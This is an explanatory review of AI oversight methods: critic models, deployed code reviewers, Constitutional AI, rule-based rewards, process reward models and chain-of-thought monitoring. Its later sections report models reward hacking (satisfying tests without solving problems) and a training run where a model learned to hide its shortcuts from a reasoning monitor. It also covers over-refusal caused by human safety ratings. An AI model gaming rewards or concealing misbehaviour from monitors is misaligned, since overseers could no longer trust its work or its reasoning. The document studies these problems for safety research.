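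To test people working with CriticGPT, the researchers gave contractors its comments as a first draft. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone, and other contractors preferred them 60% of the time. But they were no more complete than CriticGPT's own critiques. People mostly helped by filtering, since the human-AI teams reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, counts this as a case where the human-AI team did not outperform the AI alone. That seems right about the bugs found, although it leaves out the reduction in false alarms.

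In the most discouraging result, reported in an appendix, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard competitive programming problems. The contractors saw two solutions to a problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, and had twenty minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic was at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such problems and the critic got only one attempt to find the flaw. This experiment came closer than the others to the situation that motivated critiques, in which the work is too hard for the person judging it. It also measured whether people reached the correct verdict, while the main experiments measured how good the critiques were.

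The team also did not test whether ratings made with a critic's help produce a better model, which would have required separate and expensive training runs. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data, and acknowledged that a critic might introduce consistent biases.

### An announcement and a retraction

In June 2024, OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* announced that the company was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT‑like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline". The announcement states an intention, so it cannot on its own show when production use began. In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Maja Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT, so the judgement is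 informed. But they were discussing code review, and their statement doesn't rule out that some of ChatGPT's trainers used a critic for a while.

The system that OpenAI did deploy reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. OpenAI trained it as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the models behind its programming agent, Codex. Most earlier automated review tools gave a model only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. That is fast, but a change that looks harmless by itself can break something in another file. OpenAI's reviewer can read the whole repository and run code to check for suspected bugs. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training for code review improved it further.

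CriticGPT's paper had left open which balance of precision and recall was best. For the deployed reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues put precision first, because programmers stop using a tool that keeps wasting their time. They wanted it to make the comments with the highest value of

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment warns of a bug that would take 120 minutes to repair later. Checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another 20 minutes through needless work and lost trust. If the comment has an 80% chance of being correct, its expected value is 96 − 10 − 4, or 82 minutes. It would be worth making if that chance were anything above about 21%. A comment about a spelling mistake in someone's private research notes might save one minute and take two to check, so it would not be worth making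 even if it were certain to be correct.

By the same arithmetic, a comment about a rare but disastrous bug that would waste 10,000 minutes is worth making even if it has only a 0.3% chance of being correct. A reviewer tuned for everyday programming may therefore make too few comments on code where a hidden fault could do great harm. OpenAI lets users write instructions that change the balance between catching bugs and raising false alarms, and Trębacz and colleagues mention that different packages may need different guidelines.

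By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every pull request inside the company, which meets the standard for documented production use. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that many comments were useful but does not measure how many were correct, because programmers can dismiss a valid warning or accept a pointless change. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described several occasions when a comment on Trębacz's own old code seemed wrong until an hour of close study showed it was right. If checking one objection can take an expert that long, the assumption that objections are easy to judge does not always hold.

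### Why the training checker is a different system

OpenAI also uses automated checks while it trains models to write code, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that the shipped reviewer should not be used for those checks. A training checker can flag anything suspicious because no programmer has to read its false alarms, and it can have extra information about what the task required. The shipped reviewer has to guess what a programmer intended from incomplete instructions and keep that programmer's trust.

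Using the same AI reviewer to train a model and to check its work could undermine both uses. A model trained to satisfy the reviewer might start producing overcautious or oddly stylised code because such code scores well, which is the over-optimisation problem that affects reward models. The reviewer would then be less useful for checking that model's work.

Some risk remains because OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. The writer and reviewer may share blind spots, and the writer might learn to produce code that slips past review. OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often authors act on the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for code written entirely by Codex and 53% for code written by people, which the team regarded as similarly effective. In a second test, on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer consistently caught a larger share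 in human-written code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing to spend. This gap matters because researchers proposed critics to help people check models' work, but it doesn't prove a shared weakness, since the two sets of bugs may differ in difficulty.

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, since teams could treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. In the talk, Trębacz reported already seeing people rely on the reviewer this way. The company also saw fewer accepted changes that later needed bug fixes, which suggests a benefit, but it gave no figures.

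### Does the checking get better?

Other companies now run similar reviewers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents search a pull request for bugs and try to filter out false alarms before anything reaches the programmer. Anthropic runs it on nearly all its own pull requests, and the share that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A person must still approve each change. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic had used the system internally for several months before launching it that spring. GitHub gives precision the same priority as OpenAI did, and *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that its reviewer makes no comment in 29% of cases.

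Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the automated review's findings as incorrect. That figure may overstate the review's precision, because an engineer who ignores a doubtful comment may not bother to mark it. Bugs that reached users would be a better measure. *The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked back at past production incidents and found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That would be a considerable help, but most such bugs would still have to be found another way.

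Independent researchers have reported weaker results from open-source projects. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that programmers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by people. Between 85% and 87% of reviews started by an agent ended after its first comment. The 16.6% figure covers code changes suggested by many vendors' products, while OpenAI's 52.7% covers comments of every kind, so the two figures do not directly conflict. The lower figure suggests, however, that OpenAI's results may not carry over to other tools and teams.

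In a second study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), Zhong, Noei and colleagues followed 207 projects through 1.02 million pull requests as the projects introduced AI reviewers. Reviews involving AI agents often led to faster decisions, but review quality did not improve, and no combination of people and AI consistently beat human-only review on both speed and quality. The quality result is harder to trust than the speed result because the study measured quality by warning signs rather than by missed bugs. One warning sign is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests, which is almost always true of an AI reviewer set to check everything.

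Whether critiques help people check code also depends on whether people still check it. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents on GitHub, sampled pull requests by Codex that projects had accepted that autumn. Someone other than the author had reviewed only 19.2% of them, or 28.6% in repositories that belonged to companies or had some following. Many of the rest were probably in small personal projects, and the person who gave Codex the task may have read the result. But much of this code had no second human reviewer whom an AI's critique could have helped.

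### Helping the people who rate answers

In the public record, the use of critics for their original purpose, helping people check models, is still experimental. Google DeepMind had a Rater Assist Team by December 2024, when Bridgers, Jain and colleagues wrote about its work. The fullest account is a later paper by Jain and colleagues, which studied people fact-checking answers from Google's Gemini model. The paper does not state that Google uses the method to train or test Gemini. By late 2026, no developer had documented routine use of critics by human raters, which is consistent with Bodkin and colleagues' claim that scalable oversight protocols have no documented production use.

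Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual human raters averaged 75.1%. People did better than the AI only on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low. The team therefore accepted the AI's verdict on the rest and tested different ways of helping people rate the uncertain ones.

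Showing raters everything, including the AI's reasoning and verdict, did not improve their overall accuracy. They did much better than unassisted raters when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence worked better. Raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's verdict was correct, and did not fall on the others. This is a concern for critiques, because a critique argues that something is wrong and so resembles the kinds of help that people trusted too much. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a possible example from another field. Four people who rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI-written critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four raters are too few to establish a pattern, but a critic that pulls everyone towards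 the same view would remove disagreements that might have exposed its mistakes.

When the AI's confident verdicts were combined with human ratings, overall accuracy was 89.3% if the people had no help and 91.3% if they saw the AI's evidence. Practice may explain part of that gain, because the assisted ratings came from a later round that earlier participants could join. In a third round, with more experienced raters, the combination reached 90.3% without assistance. Showing these raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

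## How did AI judgements come to replace human ratings?

Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment left the uncertain sentences to people. Well before then, developers had begun to let AI models make some judgements entirely, starting with which of two answers is less harmful. Researchers call these judgements AI feedback, and training on them reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). AI feedback has only partly replaced human ratings. Anthropic's first version still relied on people to judge helpfulness, and Google still combined human and AI judgements in 2025.

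### One prompt through Constitutional AI

Anthropic's earlier assistant often gave canned refusals because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a model that would decline such requests and explain why. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and used no human labels for harm.

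The first phase starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful. Suppose someone asks it for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends an app. The model then receives a pre-written instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Next, it receives an instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble. The model goes through this cycle four times, each time under a principle drawn at random.

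The team did this for 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A model had written about three-quarters of the prompts. The team then trained a fresh pre-trained model to give the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to other prompts. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. Large models did almost as well when told to revise without a critique.

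In the second phase, the newly trained model writes two answers to the wifi question. Another model, the judge, reads the question, both answers and one principle, then chooses A or B. One principle favours the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The team recorded the probability the judge gave to each letter, so if it gave A 80%, the reward model learned to prefer A with probability 0.8. This worked much better than recording only which answer the judge chose. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the team had to limit them to between 40% and 60% to stop the trained model from giving extreme answers.

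The reward model learned from these AI choices about harm and from 135,296 human choices about helpfulness. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers then talked to pairs of models and chose the better reply at each step. They found the constitutional models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. The constitutional models were also almost never evasive. However, the comparison favoured them, because the team told these crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the workers who supplied the earlier harm labels had rewarded evasion. New human labels collected under the revised instructions might have narrowed the gap. Models trained for too long also answered most hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

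Bai and colleagues wanted AI systems to remain safe and useful once they matched or surpassed people in some abilities. They thought AI supervision might achieve this if the supervisor stayed aligned and was as capable as the system it supervised. Their AI judges became more accurate as models grew. But crowdworkers could have made every judgement in the experiment, so it could not show whether the method works beyond human ability.

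### Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic stated in January 2026 that it had first trained Claude models with Constitutional AI in 2023. In a footnote to its April 2023 policy memo, *Constitutional AI*, the company explained that the principles in the research paper are not the set it uses for Claude, so Claude had its own set by then, within four months of the paper. According to Engadget's *Anthropic explains how Claude's AI constitution protects it against adversarial inputs*, the company had first mentioned Claude's principles in March, without publishing them.

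OpenAI was using AI judges at about the same time, and published a detailed account of them in 2024. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* states that the company had used such rewards since GPT-4 launched in March 2023, including in training GPT-4o mini.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) explains why OpenAI did not simply copy Anthropic's method. A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the AI judge to decide what counts as harm, and a company with a detailed policy wants to decide that itself. Vague instructions had also caused problems with human raters, some of whom favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no help to someone in another country.

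OpenAI's researchers therefore divided the policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgemental towards the user". They also wrote rules for which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable. A request for help with a violent crime should get a brief apology and a refusal without a lecture, while a refusal to someone asking about methods of self-harm should also acknowledge how the person feels. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability φ that each statement is true. OpenAI adds these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight *w*, to the score *r* from a reward model trained only on human judgements of helpfulness:

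total reward = *r* + *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + …

Suppose *r* is 2.0 for an answer that explains how to commit the crime and 0.5 for a polite refusal. Suppose also that "contains disallowed content" has a weight of −3, and the grader gives it a probability of 0.9 for the first answer and 0 for the second. The first answer then totals 2.0 − (3 × 0.9) = −0.7 and the refusal stays at 0.5, so the refusal scores higher. The real system used around 20 such quantities for each type of request and learned the weights from example answers.

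In OpenAI's experiments, a model trained this way scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety ratings. A model trained without safety ratings scored 95.8. Training on human ratings had made the model safe but had also made it refuse too many harmless requests.

### From safety refusals to general grading

Neither company's paper had tested whether AI feedback could replace human feedback on ordinary tasks. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested this at Google, using a large PaLM 2 model to judge the answers of a much smaller one. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human feedback. For helpful conversation the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither difference was statistically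 significant. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, with people rating 88% of the resulting model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

Those were research models, but Google was also using AI judgements in its products. Its report on the first Gemini models describes giving a model variants of Google's content policy as "constitutions". The model used these to revise answers and to choose between answers, which produced training examples. Google still trained the reward model for its open Gemma models on human choices, but *Gemma* (2024) describes using a stronger model as an automatic rater to adjust the training and limit reward hacking. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes taking part of the reward from a "Critic", a model that grades answers against a fixed marking scheme, alongside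 a reward model trained on human preferences.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had its model grade itself. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using "the constitutional AI approach" for questions whose answers no program could check. Votes by DeepSeek-V3 served as the feedback, and DeepSeek added "constitutional inputs" to steer the result. The company released the model's weights publicly.

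In December 2024, OpenAI introduced another method for its reasoning models. Its paper *Deliberative alignment* argues that RLHF and Constitutional AI use written rules only to label training data, so the model has to infer the rules from examples. In the new method, OpenAI gives a model the relevant part of its safety policy with each prompt, and the model refers to the policy in its reasoning. A judge model that can also see the policy filters out poor answers. OpenAI then removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. The same judge supplies rewards in a final round of reinforcement learning. People write the policy but don't label the answers. OpenAI trained o1 this way and later listed the method among the safeguards in o3 and o4-mini.

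Rubrics, or marking schemes, let AI judges assess much more than safety. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends separate, weighted criteria grounded in expert knowledge, with deductions for common mistakes. A rubric for a medical question might give most of the marks for the right diagnosis and a few for clear wording, and subtract some for a dangerous dose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to subjects where answers cannot be verified automatically.

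AI models can also write the schemes. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of training safer agents, compared AI-written schemes with a human-revised version on 200 training examples. The scores were broadly similar, with those from GPT-5.1's scheme closest to the human-revised version's, but the human-revised version was generally stricter. An AI-written scheme may therefore fail to penalise some behaviour that people would have marked down.

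Anthropic's constitution has changed the most. The January 2026 version is long and explains its reasons, because the company wants Claude to handle new situations well and not, as a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "mechanically follow specific rules". Anthropic reports that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and good answers, and to rank possible responses. Some of this data also helps Claude learn the constitution itself, which OpenAI had found missing from Anthropic's earlier method. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite an early version of the text. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the company had used it in training. The byline of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) includes "several Claude models", so Claude has contributed to the standard it applies.

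### Errors that a judge passes on

One objection is that an AI judge passes on its own mistakes and preferences to the model it trains. Forty human labellers make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, but a single judge can repeat the same mistake in every comparison. Lee and colleagues found that the order of two answers could affect which one a judge preferred, especially when the judge was a small model. They corrected for this by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results, but developers can only correct biases they know about. The quality of the judge also matters a great deal. At OpenAI, the smallest grader judged about 44% of the yes-or-no statements correctly, and the largest about 94%.

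In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues found that most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from making up for earlier training on a weaker model's answers. Many open models had first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second step often raised their scores by more than ten percentage points. But models that simply imitated GPT-4's answers to the same questions did as well or better, and adding GPT-4's preferences on top of that helped very little. This happened even though the same model both judged the training answers and scored the final test, which should have favoured AI feedback.

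That result matters most for developers who can copy a stronger model. A company training the best model in the world has no better one to imitate, and the study tested how well models follow instructions, not whether they avoid harm. AI feedback may still help in those cases, but the result is a good reason to distrust improvements reported without a comparison to plain imitation.

Supporters reply that written principles can at least be inspected. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) points out that people can read a constitution and argue about it, whereas nobody could work out what values tens of thousands of human choices add up to by reading them. In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), about 1,000 Americans helped draft a constitution. They agreed with parts of the company's own version and differed on others, and Anthropic trained a model on the result.

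Developers cannot tell how a judge applies its principles just by reading them, so they also need to check its verdicts, which is easier when the questions are narrow. OpenAI's researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and used them to correct the grader's instructions. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) reports about 98% accuracy for a safety judge on 100 hand-made examples. These checks require a person who already knows the right answer, so they would not show whether a judge is reliable on work that people cannot assess, which is where Bai and colleagues eventually hoped to use AI supervision.

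### Why developers switched

Anthropic gave both long-term and practical reasons from the start. Bai and colleagues wanted to supervise more capable systems, but also to run experiments faster, since changing the objective would no longer require new human labels for harm. The April 2023 memo mentions models that "exceed human capabilities". It also says that the method "reduces costs of AI alignment, which incentivizes developers to adopt this method", and that fewer crowdworkers would have to read offensive text.

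OpenAI's case for rule-based rewards was almost entirely practical. The company called human feedback inefficient for "routine and repetitive tasks", noted that old ratings go out of date when a policy changes, and described the method as "cost- and time-efficient". For deliberative alignment, it named dependence on human-labelled data as a major challenge, but also warned that misaligned models could do more harm as they become more intelligent and autonomous. In its system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) described training larger models on data derived from smaller ones. It listed the benefits as better steerability, more nuance and more natural conversation, although the technique sounds like weaker systems supervising stronger ones.

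Cost, speed and closer control over refusals explain the spread of AI judges better than the goal of overseeing superhuman systems does. Developers first used AI models for judgements that people could make but that took a lot of paid labour, such as whether a refusal was rude. Anthropic's longer-term aim of overseeing superhuman systems seems sincere, and a cheap method that already works on easy cases may be a reasonable place to start. But the method saves money partly by having people look at less of what a model does. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that this would make it easier to deploy systems that nobody had thoroughly tested or observed. OpenAI gave a similar warning about its own method and suggested keeping some human feedback alongside it.

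## What became of rewarding each step of reasoning?

RLHF and most AI feedback reward a finished answer. Developers can instead reward each step of the reasoning behind it. This worked well in experiments on mathematics, but DeepSeek gave it up while developing its main reasoning model. No leading developer has clearly documented it as a lasting part of training a general-purpose model. Several companies now try to avoid basing any reward on a model's written reasoning, because they want to read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

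### Judging the work instead of the result

In April 2022 Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, urged developers to supervise process instead of outcomes. This means checking that each part of a system's work is the right thing to do before anyone knows the result, instead of adjusting the system according to how well its results turn out. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

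Ought applied the distinction to an AI that advises a business. A developer could train it on the returns from past trades, product launches and hires, so it learns to choose whatever looks good in hindsight. The developer could instead train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor who uses AI tools to examine them thoroughly.

Ought gave two reasons for preferring the second approach. The first was that nobody can collect outcomes for many important tasks. For example, a forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades can't supply training data until those decades have passed. If developers could train only on outcomes, AI would become very good at tasks with quick feedback, such as holding people's attention, and fall behind at policy, long-range planning and alignment research. The second reason was safety. A capable system trained to score well on some measure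 of success will at some point find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the work, and training without such a measure avoids this problem.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) explains the safety argument using the example of an assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly. If its reward is their total satisfaction, it can gain by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, the assistant may still influence what users want later, but that influence adds nothing to the reward for the earlier action, so training does not favour it.

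This protection requires people who understand the work well enough to judge its parts. A developer can improve computer chip layouts by measuring their power consumption and area, but needs a specialist to grade each design decision. Uesato and colleagues thought amplification or debate might eventually supply some of that understanding. Ought also conceded that developers could almost always improve a system on any single metric by training the whole system on that metric, and that computer vision and language processing had both moved to this approach. It expected strong pressure to do the same in other fields.

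Ought wanted to divide a task into small pieces that make sense on their own, with little hidden computation inside each. The simpler experiments that followed scored the lines of a solution written by a single model.

### How a process reward model scores a solution

To train a process reward model, a developer has a language model write solutions with one step per line, and a person marks the first wrong step in each solution. The developer then trains a second language model to predict, at the end of each line, whether a person would accept that step. An outcome reward model is trained on the same kind of solutions, but they are labeled only by whether the final answer was right.

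To compare whole solutions, the developer has to combine the step scores into one number. The usual way is to multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct:

*S* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Suppose a process reward model scores the four steps of a solution 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.98, which multiply to about 0.50. An outcome reward model might also give the solution 0.50, but that single score would not show that most of the doubt is about the third step.

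Another way is to take the lowest step score, here 0.6. Multiplication slightly penalizes long solutions, since twenty steps scoring 0.97 each multiply to 0.54, hardly better than the four-step solution with an obvious weak point. In practice the choice matters little. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study first released in May 2023, reported solving 78.2% of test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

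A developer can generate many solutions and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the model that wrote them unchanged. The developer can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, but this brings back the risk of over-optimisation.

### Two experiments in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems, to measure how often a model got the final answer wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. In calculating how many face masks a person uses every two days, one model wrote that there are "2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer of 12.

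A model trained only on whether its final answers were right gave wrong answers about as often as one trained to imitate human solutions step by step (23.5% versus 22.3%). But 19.8% of the first model's correct answers came from faulty reasoning, compared with 11.4% of the second's.

Uesato and colleagues trained their process reward model on 9,856 human labels for steps in 1,560 solutions. Using it to help choose among 96 attempts cut the imitation-trained model's rate of faulty reasoning to 3.5%. An outcome reward model did almost as well, at 4.4%. The outcome model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. The team suspected that it had learned to check steps because recognising a valid step is easier to learn than working out the answer.

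They warned against expecting the same result outside mathematics. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards good reasoning. In other work, bad behaviour can improve the result. For example, manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction.

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, derived from GPT-4, on harder problems from a collection of competition mathematics called MATH. They also had far more labels, about 800,000 for steps in 75,000 solutions. They mostly chose solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so each of these contained at least one mistake the reward model had missed. A simulation suggested that choosing solutions this way reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about 2.6.

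They then generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model's top-ranked solution was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model's and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen in training, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test on smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained every small model on the same solutions. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. With few labels the advantage was small, which may be why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference in final answers.

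In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI reported "a negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain", meaning that the safer method also performed better, and hoped this would encourage adoption. The claim holds for accuracy but leaves out the cost of labels. A program can check the final answer to a MATH problem for almost nothing, while OpenAI had to pay people to read the steps. OpenAI also described the work as rewarding a model for each correct step, but Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. They showed that a process reward model is good at choosing among solutions, but it was still unknown whether it would remain reliable as a training target.

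### Automatic labels and checkable answers

Researchers soon found a way to do without the human labels. They stop a solution after a given step and have the model finish it several times. If six of eight attempts succeed from the second step but only one of eight from the third, the third step probably contains the error. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits this kind of labelling to two systems from 2024, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. *BioPRM* (2026) describes how others have since built step scorers for science and medicine. Some newer scorers generate an explanation before rating a step.

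Automatic labels are cheap, but they change what a step score means. A step counts as good because it tends to lead to the right answer, not because somebody understood it and approved. In Ought's terms, this is supervision of outcomes, applied to each step. It works only if someone already knows the answer, so it cannot help with the tasks that have no observable outcome. The same has happened with agents, which act on websites or software as well as writing text. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that whether a single action was correct is often unclear, so researchers estimate it from how the whole attempt turned out.

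In 2024, DeepSeek reported that its open mathematics model, DeepSeekMath, got better results from step rewards than from rewards for the final answer alone. A year later, in the report on its much larger reasoning model R1, it listed process reward models, which score each step, among its unsuccessful attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or judge whether an intermediate one is correct. DeepSeek also found that a model-based step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that the reward model needs repeated retraining.

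For R1's reasoning, DeepSeek relied instead on automatic checks of the final answer and the output's format. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek used learned reward models only in a later stage, for general helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests.

DeepSeek's failure is compatible with OpenAI's success, because Lightman and colleagues used their scorer to choose among solutions from a fixed model, while DeepSeek needed one that would stay reliable during large-scale reinforcement learning. The labelling rules may also have suited short school solutions better than long exploratory ones. Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if the solver would have to undo it, and labelled everything after it as incorrect. Reasoning models often try an approach, notice that it fails and go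 back, so a scorer trained on such labels could penalise the recovery that a developer wants.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler reason: a program can check answers in mathematics and code, so step rewards are unnecessary there. It adds that rewards for outcomes alone may not be enough for subjective work such as creative writing. Process supervision should have the greatest advantage where nobody can check the outcome, but PRO-Step notes that research remains concentrated on formal reasoning, where it is easiest to tell whether a step is correct.

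Later papers mostly support DeepSeek's complaints. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) accepts that step scores can make learning more efficient, but warns that a model trained directly on them can exploit the scorer's quirks without reasoning any better. It considers them problematic as the main reward.

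DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning when it worked on proofs, where a correct final answer is not enough. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training a verifier to find faults in a proof, with a second check on whether those faults are real. The model that writes proofs gets a higher reward if it finds and fixes problems before submitting its work. DeepSeek then ran the verifier with extra compute to label proofs that were harder to check, and used those labels to improve it without human annotation. This is closer to Ought's idea than R1's training was, since the reward depends on whether the argument is sound. But the verifier judges only the finished proof and doesn't check the reasoning the model wrote before it.

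DeepSeekMath-V2 is a released model, so it counts as documented production use of rewards for sound reasoning, though in a specialised field. For general-purpose models, the clearest public statement is DeepSeek's explanation of why it gave up step rewards. OpenAI has not confirmed any connection between the strong result it published in 2023 and o1, its first reasoning model, which it released the following year. Google and Anthropic have not clearly confirmed using step scorers for their main models either. All three companies may use them, but that is a guess.

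### Why developers now leave the reasoning alone

Process supervision teaches a model to write reasoning that people approve of, which OpenAI listed as a safety benefit in 2023. Developers now worry about the same effect, because readers learn less about what a model is doing from its reasoning if training has taught it what that reasoning should look like.

The change followed the discovery that a model's reasoning is useful evidence of what it is doing when the reasoning itself has not been trained. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from 2025, describes a test during the training of the company's then most advanced model. An older model, GPT-4o, read the new model's chain of thought on programming tasks and looked for reward hacking, such as satisfying the tests without solving the problem. It caught far more reward hacking than a monitor that saw only the new model's actions and outputs. The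 weaker model could help supervise the stronger one only because the stronger one wrote down what it was doing. Earlier proposals had tried to achieve this kind of supervision by more elaborate means.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. By the end, the model used words related to hacking 61% less often, but features of its solutions that suggested shortcuts had become 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them had also risen, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who tracked only the words related to hacking would therefore have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. The penalty probably caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often, because in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader,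 the model kept mentioning them about as often as before.

It was a small run and did not contribute to any production model, so the exact figures may not hold for a large run. Dragan and Popa (2026) cited it in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

One exception to the policy came from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an early version of R1 was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. The reward made the reasoning easier for people to follow but slightly reduced performance, which is a form of alignment tax. It also put some pressure on the chain of thought, although only on its form.

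### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have to be careful to keep a model's reasoning from affecting its reward. A frontier model trains on many tasks, each with its own way of computing a reward, and many of these use an AI grader that reads a record of the model's work. Developers must remove the chain of thought from every such record. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had sometimes failed to do so.

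Anthropic reported that the reward calculation had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same technical error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, lists two more cases. In one, a separate error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6 to the reward calculation, mostly near the end of training. In the other, reasoning from Opus 4 was exposed, apparently because the company had not made clear whether avoiding this was a priority.

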